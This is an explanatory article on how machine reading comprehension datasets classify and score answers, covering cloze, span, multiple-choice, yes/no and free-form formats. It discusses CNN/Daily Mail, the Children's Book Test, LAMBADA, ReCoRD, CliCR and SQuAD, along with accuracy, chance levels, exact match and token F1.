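# Answer Types in Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets

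## How reading-comprehension tests sort their answers

In machine reading comprehension, a computer answers questions about a given text. Every test includes a passage, a question, and a gold answer, which the dataset stores as correct. A model receives the passage and the question, and a scoring program compares its reply with the gold answer. Researchers treat the result as a measure of language understanding, much as schools do with children's comprehension exercises. *Neural Reading Comprehension and Beyond* (Chen, 2018), a Stanford doctoral thesis whose definitions later surveys adopted, traces the idea to Wendy Lehnert, who described a question-answering program called QUALM in 1977. Lehnert held that answering questions is the best evidence of understanding, because a question can be about any aspect of a story.

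The tests stayed small for decades. A 1999 collection by Lynette Hirschman and colleagues had 120 third- to sixth-grade stories. A system only had to return the sentence that contained the answer, and systems of the time did this correctly for 30 to 40% of questions. Large datasets arrived from 2015 on, and *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster, 2021) surveys 60 of them in English alone.

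Reading-comprehension datasets differ in their answer format, the form an answer must take. Some require a missing word, others a phrase copied from the passage or a letter from a list of options. The format determines how a program can grade answers and how high a score guessing would get, so 70% on yes/no questions is a very different result from 70% on copied phrases. Surveys classify the formats in several incompatible ways, which readers soon notice when they compare scores across datasets.

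### One fact in six formats

The span question in the table below comes from SQuAD, a dataset of questions on Wikipedia paragraphs. It is about a passage that begins "With Rivera having been a linebacker with the Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX". The other rows put the same fact in other forms.

| Answer format | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | In Super Bowl XX, Rivera played for the ____. | Chicago Bears |
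| Span | What team did Rivera play for in Super Bowl XX? | Characters 46 to 59 of the passage: "Chicago Bears" |
| Multiple choice | What team did Rivera play for in Super Bowl XX? (A) Denver Broncos (B) Chicago Bears (C) Carolina Panthers (D) New England Patriots | B |
| Yes/no | Did Rivera play for the Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX? | Yes |
| Number | Rivera was a Bears linebacker in which Super Bowl? Answer in digits. | 20 |
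| Free-form | What did Rivera do in Super Bowl XX? | He was a linebacker for the Chicago Bears. |

A cloze question is a sentence with a word or phrase deleted, and the answer fills the gap. A span is an unbroken stretch of words copied from the passage, and a task that requires one is called extractive. In the multiple-choice row, the wrong options, A, C and D, are called distractors. The digits "20" do not appear in the passage, so a reader has to convert the Roman numeral. The free-form answer is the one stored in the dataset, but many other sentences would also be acceptable.

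*QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) compares answer formats using the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879". In the extractive format, the question "When was Einstein born?" has the answer "1879 (token 5)", meaning the fifth word of the sentence. In the free-form format, the same question has the answer "1879 (generated)". The two items differ only in what other answers a system could have given, which are limited to words from the sentence in the extractive format and unrestricted in the free-form format.

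### The competing lists

Chen's list is the one most later work starts from. The thesis writes the task as a function f(p, q) → a, from a passage p and a question q to an answer a, which a model learns from examples. Four types follow from what a may be:

- **Cloze:** the question contains a placeholder, and a comes either from a set of choices or from the whole vocabulary V.
- **Multiple choice:** a is one of k candidates {a₁, …, aₖ}, with k often equal to 4.
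- **Span prediction:** a is a pair of positions (start, end) with 1 ≤ start ≤ end ≤ l, where l is the length of the passage in words.
- **Free-form answer:** a is any sequence of words from V, of any length.

Bai and Wang (2021) call this the traditional categorization in *More Than Reading Comprehension*. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on the morals of fables, still uses it to sort earlier datasets.

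Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension*, keep Chen's four types and give each a formula. With P for the passage, Q for the question, A for the answer and F for the function the model learns, they read:

- **Cloze:** A = F(P − {A}), where A is a word or entity that someone has removed from P.
- **Multiple choice:** Aᵢ = F(P, Q, {A₁, …, Aₙ}).
- **Span extraction:** A = F(P, Q), where A is a continuous run of words tᵢ, …, tᵢ₊ₖ in P.
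- **Free answering:** A = F(P, Q), where either A ⊆ P or A ⊈ P.

The cloze formula doesn't fit the example that Liu and colleagues print beside it well. The passage in that example is a news story with codes in place of names, and it still contains the answer, "ent193". The blank is in a separate sentence about the story, so nothing has been removed from P. The free-answering formula excludes no possible answer, since any string either is or is not part of the passage. Chen's version is just as broad, because the set of all word sequences includes every span and every option. Free-form is therefore the format in which a dataset doesn't restrict the answer, and the other formats are restricted versions of it. Rogers and colleagues note that, in practice, any other format becomes free-form if the system generates its answer instead of selecting it.

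Dzendzik and colleagues use five types: cloze, multiple choice, boolean (yes/no), extractive and generative. They add boolean to Chen's types and call free-form answers generative. Their table lists 18 multiple-choice datasets, 9 cloze, 7 generative, 6 extractive and 3 boolean, with separate groups for conversational datasets and those that mix types. Rogers and colleagues use four types: extractive, multi-choice, categorical and freeform. Categorical covers any answer from a strictly predefined set, most prominently yes/no. They treat cloze as a question format rather than an answer format, alongside ordinary questions, search queries and unfinished stories.

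| What the answer looks like | Chen | Dzendzik and colleagues | Rogers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A missing word | cloze | cloze | (a question format) |
| A stretch of the passage | span prediction | extractive | extractive |
| One of several options | multiple choice | multiple choice | multi-choice |
| Yes or no | no class | boolean | categorical |
| A number | no class | no class | categorical |
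| The model's own words | free-form | generative | freeform |

More recent papers choose the categories they need from these lists. *A Collection of Question Answering Datasets for Norwegian* (2025) uses the extractive, multiple-choice and free-form labels from Rogers and colleagues. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) reviews benchmarks for language models in general and uses only three groups: short or long answers, multiple choice, and true/false or yes/no. Most of the benchmarks it reviews have a single question type. Multiple choice is the most common type, and true/false or yes/no is the rarest.

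### Where the lists break down

Cloze causes most of the difficulty in sorting answers, because the term describes the question rather than the answer. A blank in a sentence doesn't specify whether the solver picks from a list, copies from the passage or draws on the whole vocabulary. Chen's definition allows either a set of choices or the whole vocabulary, V. Dzendzik and colleagues define cloze by the form of the question but classify it as an answer type. They distinguish cloze items with options from ordinary multiple choice by whether the answer completes the question as a grammatical sentence, which also depends on the form of the question.

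The formats overlap most in the Children's Book Test, whose items delete a word from a sentence in a children's story. Each question is a cloze, but it is also multiple choice, because the solver gets ten candidate words, and extractive, because the candidates come from the preceding sentences of the story. Rogers and colleagues use this dataset to argue that the formats "do not form a strict taxonomy". They add that extraction is in principle also multiple choice, with every possible span of the passage as an option, though most spans would make no sense to a human reader.

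In *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2020) found that 29 of the 57 tasks they collected fitted more than one of the four traditional types. One of their examples is a sentence from Who-did-What, a dataset of news stories, that Chen had already used to illustrate cloze. The sentence is about the football manager Juande Ramos and has a blank for the player who may leave. The options are Robbie Keane and Dimitar Berbatov, and both names occur in the passage.

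Their remedy is to give up the single list and describe each task on four independent axes:

- **Corpus:** text only, or text with images. Text only makes up 89% of the tasks.
- **Question:** natural, cloze or synthetic. A synthetic question is a string of terms such as "(Hanging gardens of Mumbai, country, ?)".
- **Answer type:** multiple choice (47%) or natural, which means that the solver sees no options (53%).
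- **Answer source:** a span of the passage (30%) or free-form (70%).

On these axes a task can be cloze, multiple choice and extractive at the same time without contradiction, which is an improvement. The axes help less with agreeing on how to classify particular datasets. Zeng and colleagues classify the answers in BookTest, a larger relative of the Children's Book Test, as spans in their text but as free-form in their table. They print the Who-did-What item with two lettered options, but list the dataset in the table as having none. They also mark the Children's Book Test as free-form, although Bai and Wang describe its candidates as words from the passage. The axes also have no category for yes/no answers.

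Other disagreements come from facts about a dataset that no label captures. Bai and Wang label TriviaQA "span of words", Dzendzik and colleagues label it generative, and Zeng and colleagues label it free-form. Its makers took questions and answers from quiz websites, then searched for documents and kept those that contained the answer string. The answer is therefore in the text, but nobody marked it there while reading. Dzendzik and colleagues call a dataset generative when it doesn't store the answer's position in the passage, even if the answer occurs there. Their label therefore doesn't show whether a model could solve the task by copying from the passage.

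Free-form and abstractive answers are different. An answer is abstractive when its wording or content cannot simply be copied from the passage. In Dzendzik and colleagues' example of a generative item, the passage mentions a "crowd of protesting students", the question is what the students are doing, and the gold answer is "Protesting". Liu and colleagues' example of free answering is a question about why Rachel Carson wrote an essay, and most of the gold answer repeats one of the source texts nearly word for word. Both answers are free-form, but neither is abstractive in any serious sense. An answer can also be abstractive without being free-form. In an item from DROP, a dataset of questions that need arithmetic or counting, a painting sells for $16.3 million against an estimate of $12 million, and the question is how many more dollars it sold for than estimated. The answer, 4300000, does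 not appear in the passage, but the dataset requires a bare number, so there is no freedom of wording. Zeng and colleagues classify this item as free-form, presumably because their only alternative is a span.

### Form, content and reasoning

"Number" and "date" name an answer's semantic type, such as a person, a place, a date or a quantity, whereas "span" names its format. The two vary independently. Every answer in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a span, but 8.9% are dates, 10.9% other numbers, 12.9% persons, 4.4% locations and 31.8% common noun phrases such as "property damage". The rest are other names and assorted phrases and clauses. A single semantic type can also appear in any format. For example, "1879" is a date whether a model copies it from the passage, picks it from two options or writes it without being given options.

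Even careful classifications of answer format can depend partly on content. Rogers and colleagues extend their categorical format to answers limited to one semantic type with a clear measure of similarity, such as dates and numbers. The reason is practical, since a program can check a number with little concern for wording. But a number is not chosen from a few fixed options, as yes or no is, so a random guess is much less likely to be correct.

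Semantic type still affects scores. Rajpurkar and colleagues' logistic regression model reached an F1 (a measure of word overlap, defined below) of 72.1% on dates and 31.2% on verb phrases, while humans scored 93.9% and 82.4%. The researchers attributed the model's success on dates and numbers to the small number of plausible candidates in a typical passage. A dataset with more dates would have raised the model's overall score, even with the same format.

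The amount of reasoning a question requires is separate from its answer type. Rogers and colleagues warn against treating extractive question answering as one cohesive problem, since datasets in that format "can differ wildly" in what they demand. "What team did Rivera play for in Super Bowl XX?" and the DROP question "Which kicker kicked the most field goals?" are both answered with a span, but the second requires a reader to find every field goal in a match report, group them by kicker and compare the totals. Yes/no questions vary just as widely. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (2026) gives the example of whether the average salary of London employees is higher than the company-wide average, which requires calculating two averages and comparing them. The paper concludes that answer type determines how to evaluate a reply but has no bearing on the reasoning behind it,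 so its own stress test holds the type fixed while varying the steps required.

Liu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They rank the four formats from 1 to 4 on several qualities, including how well each tests understanding, where they put free answering at the top and consider cloze a poor test. The ranking is based on their judgement, not an experiment, but it has some merit. A span format rules out questions whose answers the passage does not state, which Rogers and colleagues point out makes it hard to ask about an author's intentions or unstated conclusions. Multiple choice and free-form have no such limit. The format therefore restricts which questions a dataset can include, but a dataset may not use the full range its format allows, and plenty of free-form questions are simple look-ups.

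### Who decides the type

A figure such as "66% of the answers are numbers" depends on who or what did the sorting.

Sometimes a dataset's design determines the answer type. Every SQuAD answer is a span because the crowdworkers who wrote the questions had to highlight the answer in the paragraph. In BioASQ, a biomedical question-answering challenge, each record has a "type" field. *Adaptive Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Question Answering* (2026) describes the factoid type as covering an entity, a number or a similar short expression, so the field can't be used to measure how a model does on numbers.

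In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) had annotators answer their own questions and choose whether each answer was a span, a date or a number. Numbers were allowed only where the question named a unit, as in "How many yards did Brady run?". For their statistics, they then ran an automatic entity tagger over the same answers. The tagger classified 66.1% as numbers, 12.2% as persons, 7.3% as other entities, 3.5% as verb phrases, 1.5% as dates and 9.4% as other. Its categories don't include "span" because it processes only the answer string, without information about where the string came from.

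*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sorts answers by the wording of the question instead. Questions that start with "who" go to Name, "where" to Place, "how many" to Number, and so on through eight types. Bool describes the answer's format rather than its content, and String takes whatever is left over. The rules are easy to apply but make mistakes. On Quoref, a dataset about who or what a pronoun refers to, they mislabelled dates and years so often that Ho and colleagues left those questions out. The count of 14 "Year" questions in the whole sample of 4,193 therefore partly reflects the sorting method.

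Language models now do some of this sorting. In *Agentic AutoRAG* (2026), a component called the Composer gives each exam question one of seven fixed types. "Extraction" means an answer from a single span, while "numeric (single-span)" means a calculation on numbers within one span, so the list sorts by a mix of source, content and reasoning. Unlike the older schemes, this one includes a check on numeric questions. The Composer must supply a formula, and a validator rejects the question if the formula does not yield the stated answer.

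The prompt now sets the answer format. A span-prediction system like Chen's outputs start and end positions, so it can only answer with text from the passage, whereas a chat model can write anything. *BOS Summary* (2026) prompts models with lettered options on the exam dataset RACE. On the conversational dataset QuAC, it instructs them to answer "using a span from the passage" or else reply exactly CANNOTANSWER. The QuAC task is extractive only if the model follows this instruction. A model that understands the passage but phrases its answer as a sentence has broken the format, and how many points it loses depends on the scoring rule.

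### Accuracy and the chance level

For multiple choice, yes/no and cloze items with a list of candidates, the usual score is accuracy:

accuracy = number of correct replies ÷ number of questions

The chance level is the expected score from random guessing. With k equally likely options it is 1/k, which is 50% for yes/no questions, 25% for four options, and 10% for the ten candidates in the Children's Book Test. Who-did-What has 3.5 choices on average, so chance is about 29%. When the gold answers are unbalanced, systems should instead be compared with the majority baseline, which is the score from always giving the most common answer. If 65% of the gold answers are "yes", that baseline is 65%.

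Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses blindly on the others. With chance level c, its accuracy will be s + (1 − s)c, and so

s = (accuracy − c) ÷ (1 − c)

An accuracy of 70% then corresponds to answering 40% of the questions without guessing on a balanced yes/no test, 60% with four options and 67% with ten. Real models seldom guess completely at random, since they rule out some options and favour others. This makes s a rough correction at best, but comparing s is still better than comparing raw accuracies.

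A random guess is very unlikely to pick the right span, though the odds depend on how the guess is made. A passage of n words contains n(n + 1)/2 spans. The fourteen words about Rivera contain 105, and a paragraph of 117 words, which Bai and Wang give as SQuAD's average, contains 6,903. With one gold span in such a paragraph, a uniform guess would succeed about once in 7,000 tries. The random baseline in Rajpurkar and colleagues did far better, with 1.3% of its answers exactly right. It chose only from phrases that a parser had marked as grammatical units, and most questions had several gold answers it could match.

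### Exact match and token F1

Short answers without options need a rule for comparing strings, and the field took over the two that Rajpurkar and colleagues used for SQuAD. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) gives a reply 1 if it is then identical to a gold answer and 0 otherwise, and the dataset's EM is the average over all questions. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

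precision = shared words ÷ words in the reply

recall = shared words ÷ words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Take the gold answer "Chicago Bears" and the reply "Rivera played for the Chicago Bears". Without the article the reply has five words, two of which are in the gold answer. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/2 = 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 1 ÷ 1.4 = 0.57. EM is 0, although the reply is correct. Other replies to the same question fare as follows:

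| Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 | EM | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Bears | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | yes |
| Bears | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 | yes |
| Rivera played for the Chicago Bears | 2/5 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 | yes |
| Rivera never played for the Chicago Bears | 2/6 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | no |
| Chicago Cubs | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0 | no |

A true sentence and its denial score only 0.07 apart, and the denial scores the same as the name of a baseball team. This flaw was tolerable for systems that could only select words from the passage, since their answers could include "never" only if the passage already had it in the right place. It is more serious for models that write their own answers, and some researchers now use a model grader, a language model that judges whether an answer means the same as the gold answer.

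Datasets usually soften the string rules by storing several gold answers per question, scoring the reply against each and keeping the best result. With "Bears" as a second gold answer, the one-word reply in the table would rise to 1 on both measures. Dua and colleagues made the rule stricter for numbers in DROP. If the gold answer is "44 yards" and the reply is "42 yards", ordinary F1 gives 0.5 for the word "yards", but DROP's version gives 0 whenever the numbers differ. Free-form answers longer than a phrase have no settled measure. Chen noted in 2018 that researchers commonly used word-overlap scores from machine translation and summarisation, such as BLEU and ROUGE.

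## Fill-in-the-blank answers: CNN/Daily Mail and the Children's Book Test

Wilson Taylor proposed the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The more deleted words people can restore, the easier the text. Machine reading researchers adopted it mainly because nobody has to write questions or mark answers by hand. A program can delete a word from any sentence and use that word as the gold answer. Before 2015, collections of real text with questions held only hundreds of examples, too few to train a neural network. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) made more than a million examples by deleting names from news summaries.

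### From news summaries to questions

The CNN and Daily Mail websites printed a few bullet points with each article, which summarised it in fresh wording. Hermann and colleagues used them as follows:

1. They collected 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles with their bullet points.
2. Software found the names in each text and worked out which expressions referred to the same person or thing, a step called coreference resolution.
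3. For each name in a bullet point, a program made one question by putting X in its place. A bullet point with three names therefore gave three questions.
4. The program dropped questions whose answer did not occur in the article, along with very long articles.
5. It replaced every name with a marker such as "ent193", using the same marker wherever the software had found the same entity, and reshuffled the markers each time a model loaded the item.

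This gave 380,298 training questions from CNN and 879,450 from the Daily Mail. The Daily Mail's validation set, a separate batch of questions for tuning models, includes one from a story about the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson:

| | Original | With markers |
|---|---|---|
| Article (extracts) | The BBC producer allegedly struck by Jeremy Clarkson … producer Oisin Tymon | the ent381 producer allegedly struck by ent212 … producer ent193 |
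| Question | Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson | producer X will not press charges against ent212 |
| Answer | Oisin Tymon | ent193 |

The article's first sentence reports that the producer will not press charges but doesn't name him. His name appears later, in a sentence about the attack, so a reader has to recognize that both sentences are about the same man. Someone who followed the affair could answer the original question from memory, but not the version with markers, because "ent193" means nothing outside this article and Tymon may have a different number the next time.

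The markers also block guesses from word statistics. Hermann and colleagues give the headline "Could Saccharin help beat X?", which a language model trained on the Daily Mail would complete with "cancer" without the article. But the markers only remove outside knowledge and leave shortcuts within the article, so the paper's conclusion that performance on its data "truly measures reading comprehension capability" goes too far. Always choosing the article's most frequent entity was right for 33.2% of CNN test questions, compared with about 4% for a random pick from an article's roughly 25 entities. A second baseline aligned the question with each mention of an entity and chose the entity whose surrounding words matched most closely. It reached 50.9% on CNN and 55.5% on the Daily Mail, about 13 points behind the best neural networks in the study.

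### What the CNN questions required

In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) read 100 randomly chosen CNN questions and sorted them by what a reader needs to do to answer them. They then counted how many their two systems, a neural network and a classifier with eight hand-designed features, got right.

| Category | What the question involves | Questions | Classifier correct | Network correct |
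|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The words around the blank also surround the answer in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrasing | One sentence of the article says the same in other words | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | No sentence matches fully, but some words or ideas overlap | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences | The reader must combine sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Coreference errors | The software gave one entity two markers, or made a similar mistake | 8 | 4 | 3 |
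| Ambiguous or very hard | A human could not answer with confidence | 17 | 2 | 1 |

In an exact-match item, the question contains the statement that "it's clear" one group "is leaning toward" X, where X marks the blank, and the article has the same phrase with the answer filled in. In a paraphrasing item, X understands why a player won't appear at his tournament, and the article quotes X saying that the player called to tell him he wouldn't be there. One of the coreference errors concerns a rapper who cancelled a show for a student fraternity. The fraternity is labelled entity280 in the question and entity249 in the article, so the labels no longer show that both mentions refer to the same group.

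Hermann and colleagues wrote that most of their queries required several sentences to answer, but Chen and colleagues found that only two in 100 did. The preprocessing may explain part of the gap. The software gives "he" and "Clarkson" the same marker, so a model doesn't have to connect them across sentences.

The last two categories make up 25 of the 100 sampled questions, so Chen and colleagues put the ceiling for any system at about 75%, plus lucky guesses. Their network scored 73.6% on the CNN test set, and five networks averaged together scored 77.6%. Lucky guesses can lift a score above 75%. The single network got four of the 25 bad questions right, and a perfect reader with the same luck would score 79%. The ceiling is also uncertain because the sample is small, and the true share of bad questions could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 34%. The researchers also relied on their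 own judgement of what people could answer, rather than testing a group of readers. Even so, a score of 75% on this dataset is close to the best possible, and it does not mean that a system understands three articles in four. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a later dataset of questions on CNN articles, already described the strongest models as nearly level with humans on the earlier dataset.

Some of the bad questions are caused by the markers. An appendix by Hermann and colleagues includes a bombing story in which a "car bomb detonated near police vehicle in X". The article mentions both a city and its province, and once markers replace both names, either fits the blank. The gold answer is the city, so the model was marked wrong for choosing the province. In another item, the software failed to link "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge", so she had two markers, and the model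 chose the wrong one.

### The Children's Book Test

In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) applied deletion to stories, which have no summaries. They took 108 out-of-copyright children's books from Project Gutenberg and cut them into runs of 21 sentences. The first 20 form the passage, and a program deletes one word from the 21st. The model chooses between the deleted word and nine others drawn at random from words of the same class in the passage. An automatic tagger assigns the four classes, which are named entities, common nouns, verbs and prepositions. The training set has 669,343 questions and the test set has 10,000. Hill and colleagues left names unchanged because they wanted to reward background knowledge.

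In an example from the Children's Book Test, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper dislikes female teachers and will encourage the boys to misbehave. Cropper then drives her home and is charming. The next sentence contains the blank: "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little." To find the answer, Baxter, a reader must recall who gave the warning and see why Esther now doubts it. The passage had too few names to fill the list of ten candidates, so the list has three names (Baxter, Cropper and Esther) and seven common nouns (course, fingers, manner, objection, opinion, right and spite). Only Baxter and Cropper are plausible after "Mr.", which raises the chance of a lucky guess from 10% to 50%.

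Hill and colleagues tested how much the passage helps by giving some people only the sentence with the blank and others the full 21 sentences. They did the same with an LSTM, a type of neural network then standard for predicting words.

| Missing word | People, last sentence only | People, full text | Gain | LSTM, last sentence only | LSTM, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 52.0% | 81.6% | 29.6 | 40.8% | 41.8% |
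| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% | 17.2 | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% | 11.2 | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% | 3.2 | 80.2% | 79.1% |

Each human figure is based on roughly 250 answers, so the gain of 3.2 points for prepositions could be due to chance. The gain of 11 points for verbs is too large to dismiss, although Hill and colleagues call the wider context unimportant for verbs as well. The LSTM made almost no use of the passage in any class. It still beat people on prepositions, probably because several prepositions often fit and people chose a valid one that the author had not used. An average over the four classes would therefore have overstated how much the LSTM used the passage. Names and nouns are the informative part of the test, and on names the best network, which could access short windows of text around each candidate, reached 66.6%.

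### Later datasets and their filters

Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, objected that nobody had checked whether the Children's Book Test items needed their passages. In a sample that Hill and colleagues examined, people failed on about a fifth of the blanks even with the passage, and many of those they could fill were just as easy from the last sentence alone. LAMBADA keeps only the items in between. Its passages come from unpublished novels, average about five and a half sentences, and always omit the last word. Each candidate passage went through four filters:

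1. Four simple language models tried to predict the word. If any of them gave it a probability of 0.00175 or more, the passage was out.
2. One person read the whole passage and had to guess the exact word.
3. A second person had to do the same.
4. Up to ten other people saw only the last sentence, with three guesses each. If anyone found the word, the passage was out.

About one in 25 of the passages that people saw remained, leaving 10,022. In one, Julia tells a man that he only has to click the shutter on top. In the last sentence, he throws away his cigarette and takes the ____. The answer is "camera", which is hard to guess from the last sentence alone.

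The models of the time scored between 0 and 0.1% on LAMBADA, although one of them, an LSTM, predicted 21.9% of final words in unfiltered passages from the same novels. The first filter made low scores almost inevitable, as Paperno and colleagues acknowledge. Human selection also changed the content of the test. Nearly half the answers are proper nouns, and over 80% of the passages contain the answer somewhere before the blank, compared with less than 15% before people filtered them. LAMBADA therefore mostly tests whether a model can keep track of who and what a story is about, and less often whether it can infer something unstated. A fresh reader might not score 100% either, since in the third step the second person missed roughly two in five of the words that the first had guessed.

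For *ReCoRD*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) returned to CNN and Daily Mail articles and tried to remove questions that only paraphrase the passage. Each passage is the opening of an article plus its bullet points, and each question is a later sentence from the same article that shares no three-word sequence with the passage. In one example, the passage reports a lawsuit claiming that Led Zeppelin took "Stairway to Heaven" from the song "Taurus". In the question, parts of "Stairway to Heaven" sound almost identical to portions of X. To fill in X, a reader has to know that a copied song sounds like its source.

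This process yielded 770,000 questions. Zhang and colleagues discarded the 68% that an existing reading model could answer, then those that crowdworkers got wrong, and kept 120,730. They judged that 75% of a sample of 100 questions required common sense, 3% required only paraphrase, and 6% were ambiguous. People gave exactly the right answer to 91.3% of test questions, and the best model to 45.4%. The human score comes from a third worker answering questions that two others had already answered correctly. Before this filtering, workers answered only about half of the questions correctly.

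Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *CliCR*, applied the method to medicine without having people filter the questions. Doctors who publish in *BMJ Case Reports* end each report with "learning points", and a program deletes a medical term from one of these. In one example, the doctors advise caution when a patient comes off steroids, "to avoid ____", and the answer is "relapse". The passages are about 1,500 words long, and 59% of the answers occur in them word for word. Šuster and Daelemans judged about 16% of a sample of 100 questions unanswerable, often because the doctors had put new information in the learning points. A reader with medical training got only 35% exactly right, but this score depends as much on the questions and the scoring as on the reader's ability.

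### Scoring with and without candidates

When a dataset supplies candidates, the score is accuracy. A language model can answer by trying each candidate c in the blank and keeping the one that makes the whole sentence most probable:

answer = the c with the highest p(q₁ … qₖ₋₁, c, qₖ₊₁ … qₗ)

Here q₁ to qₗ are the words of the sentence and k is the position of the blank. Hill and colleagues scored their LSTM this way, so it could also use the words after the blank. In LAMBADA, nothing follows the blank and there are no candidates. The model must give the right word a higher probability than every other word in its vocabulary, which had 60,000 entries in the original experiments. A synonym counts as wrong, which is fair only because two people had already guessed the same word.

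Medical terms vary too much for this rule. Šuster and Daelemans added about four synonyms per answer from a medical thesaurus and reported both EM and token F1. They also compared answers by word vectors, so that "kidney breakdown" could earn credit for "renal failure". One network scored 33.2 on F1 and 24.5% on EM when the passage had its medical terms marked and coded. Without the marking, its F1 barely changed, at 33.9, but its EM fell to 14.9% because it gave longer answers, such as "interval CT scans of the chest" for "chest CT".

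| Dataset | Missing item | Candidates | Score | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Name in a summary | About 25 markers in the article | Accuracy | Ceiling of about 75%, by estimate |
| Children's Book Test | Word in the next sentence | 10 words | Accuracy | 71–83%, by class |
| LAMBADA | Last word | None | Exact word | Two people right on every item, by selection |
| ReCoRD | Name in a later sentence | Names marked in the passage | EM and F1 | 91.3% EM |
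| CliCR | Medical term | None supplied | EM, F1 and others | 35% EM, 53.7 F1 (expert) |

### Cloze tests in 2025 and 2026

The model scores above are for small networks from 2015 to 2018 and don't show what current systems can do. Researchers still use LAMBADA regularly, mostly to compare ways of building and training language models. It is one of 22 tasks in the DCLM CORE test suite, which is meant to give a low-variance signal across different training budgets, according to *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026). *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses the suite to compare model designs, correcting each task's accuracy for lucky guesses with the formula given earlier. The correction matters little for LAMBADA, where a blind guess almost never succeeds.

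Current models process text in tokens, which can be shorter than a word, and this suite counts an answer as correct only if every token of the missing word is the model's first choice. Small differences in procedure can still make scores incomparable. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) runs LAMBADA once within the suite, with a start-of-text marker, and once alone, without it, and warns against mixing the two results. *SMELT* (2026) reports both accuracy and the probability that a model assigns to the gold answer, which shows gradual improvement that right-or-wrong scoring misses.

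Other researchers convert ordinary questions into fill-in-the-blank ones. *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026) tests new architectures on cloze versions of six question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA and DROP, and calls this "cloze recall". "Cloze" can also mean scoring multiple-choice options by the probability of their text, as in *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026).

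More recent fill-in-the-blank tests of comprehension use longer blanks. *SCOP* (2025) removes five whole sentences from the introduction of a research paper, mixes them with two distractors from elsewhere in the paper, and asks a model to put the original five back. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) masks an entire event in a narrative. Models did better when only part of the event was missing and worse when two or three consecutive events were.

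Psychologists use cloze answers to study how people predict words. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) finds that larger models usually match people's answers better than smaller ones, but warns against replacing human cloze tests with model estimates before researchers understand how people and models make their predictions.

Cloze tests can also detect the memorised knowledge that Hermann and colleagues wanted to exclude. *OWL* (2025) checks whether a model has memorised a novel by having it restore a character's name in an excerpt, a task called a "name cloze". To test reading instead, datasets now use invented names rather than shuffled markers. *MemoReason* (2026) has an AI agent replace the people and places in a document with fictitious ones that have pronounceable names and are of the right type. It also keeps related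 words consistent, such as a place and the name for its inhabitants. A reader can therefore still tell a city from a province, which was not possible with markers like "ent67" and "ent85". *SynthWorlds* (2025), which also renames entities, still had to delete pages where an unchanged word revealed the original, such as a statement that einsteinium is named after a scientist with an invented name.

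## Answers copied from the passage: SQuAD and SQuAD 2.0

Programs can generate cloze questions cheaply, but each one is a sentence with a blank in it. For SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues instead paid people to write questions in ordinary English. Their one restriction was that each answer had to be a span, a continuous stretch of text from the passage. The 2016 dataset has 107,785 questions, about 40 times as many as MCTest, an earlier set of hand-written questions.

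### How SQuAD was made

1. The researchers took the 10,000 most prominent articles in English Wikipedia, judged by the links between pages. They drew 536 of these at random and cut them into 23,215 paragraphs.
2. A crowdworker read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it, and highlighted the smallest segment that answered each one. The web page reminded workers to use their own words and blocked copying from the paragraph.
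3. For the development and test sets, at least two other workers saw the questions without the answers and marked the shortest span that answered each. Most questions in these sets therefore have three or more gold answers.

In one passage, precipitation "falls under gravity", and a worker asked what causes precipitation to fall. To find the answer, "gravity", a reader has to see that "under" introduces a cause here, not a place. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 questions by hand and found that 13.6% required a reader to combine sentences. That is well above the two in 100 that Chen and colleagues counted in the CNN data, but most questions could still be answered from a single sentence.

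The answers are also more varied than those in CNN, which are all names. In SQuAD, two-thirds are something else:

| Semantic answer type | Share | Made up of | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and other numbers | 19.8% | Dates 8.9%, other numbers 10.9% | 19 October 1512; 12 |
| Proper nouns | 32.6% | Persons 12.9%, locations 4.4%, other entities 15.3% | Thomas Coke; Germany; ABC Sports |
| Common noun phrases | 31.8% | | property damage |
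| The rest | 15.8% | Verb phrases 5.5%, adjective phrases 3.9%, clauses 3.7%, other 2.7% | returned to Earth; second-largest; quietly |

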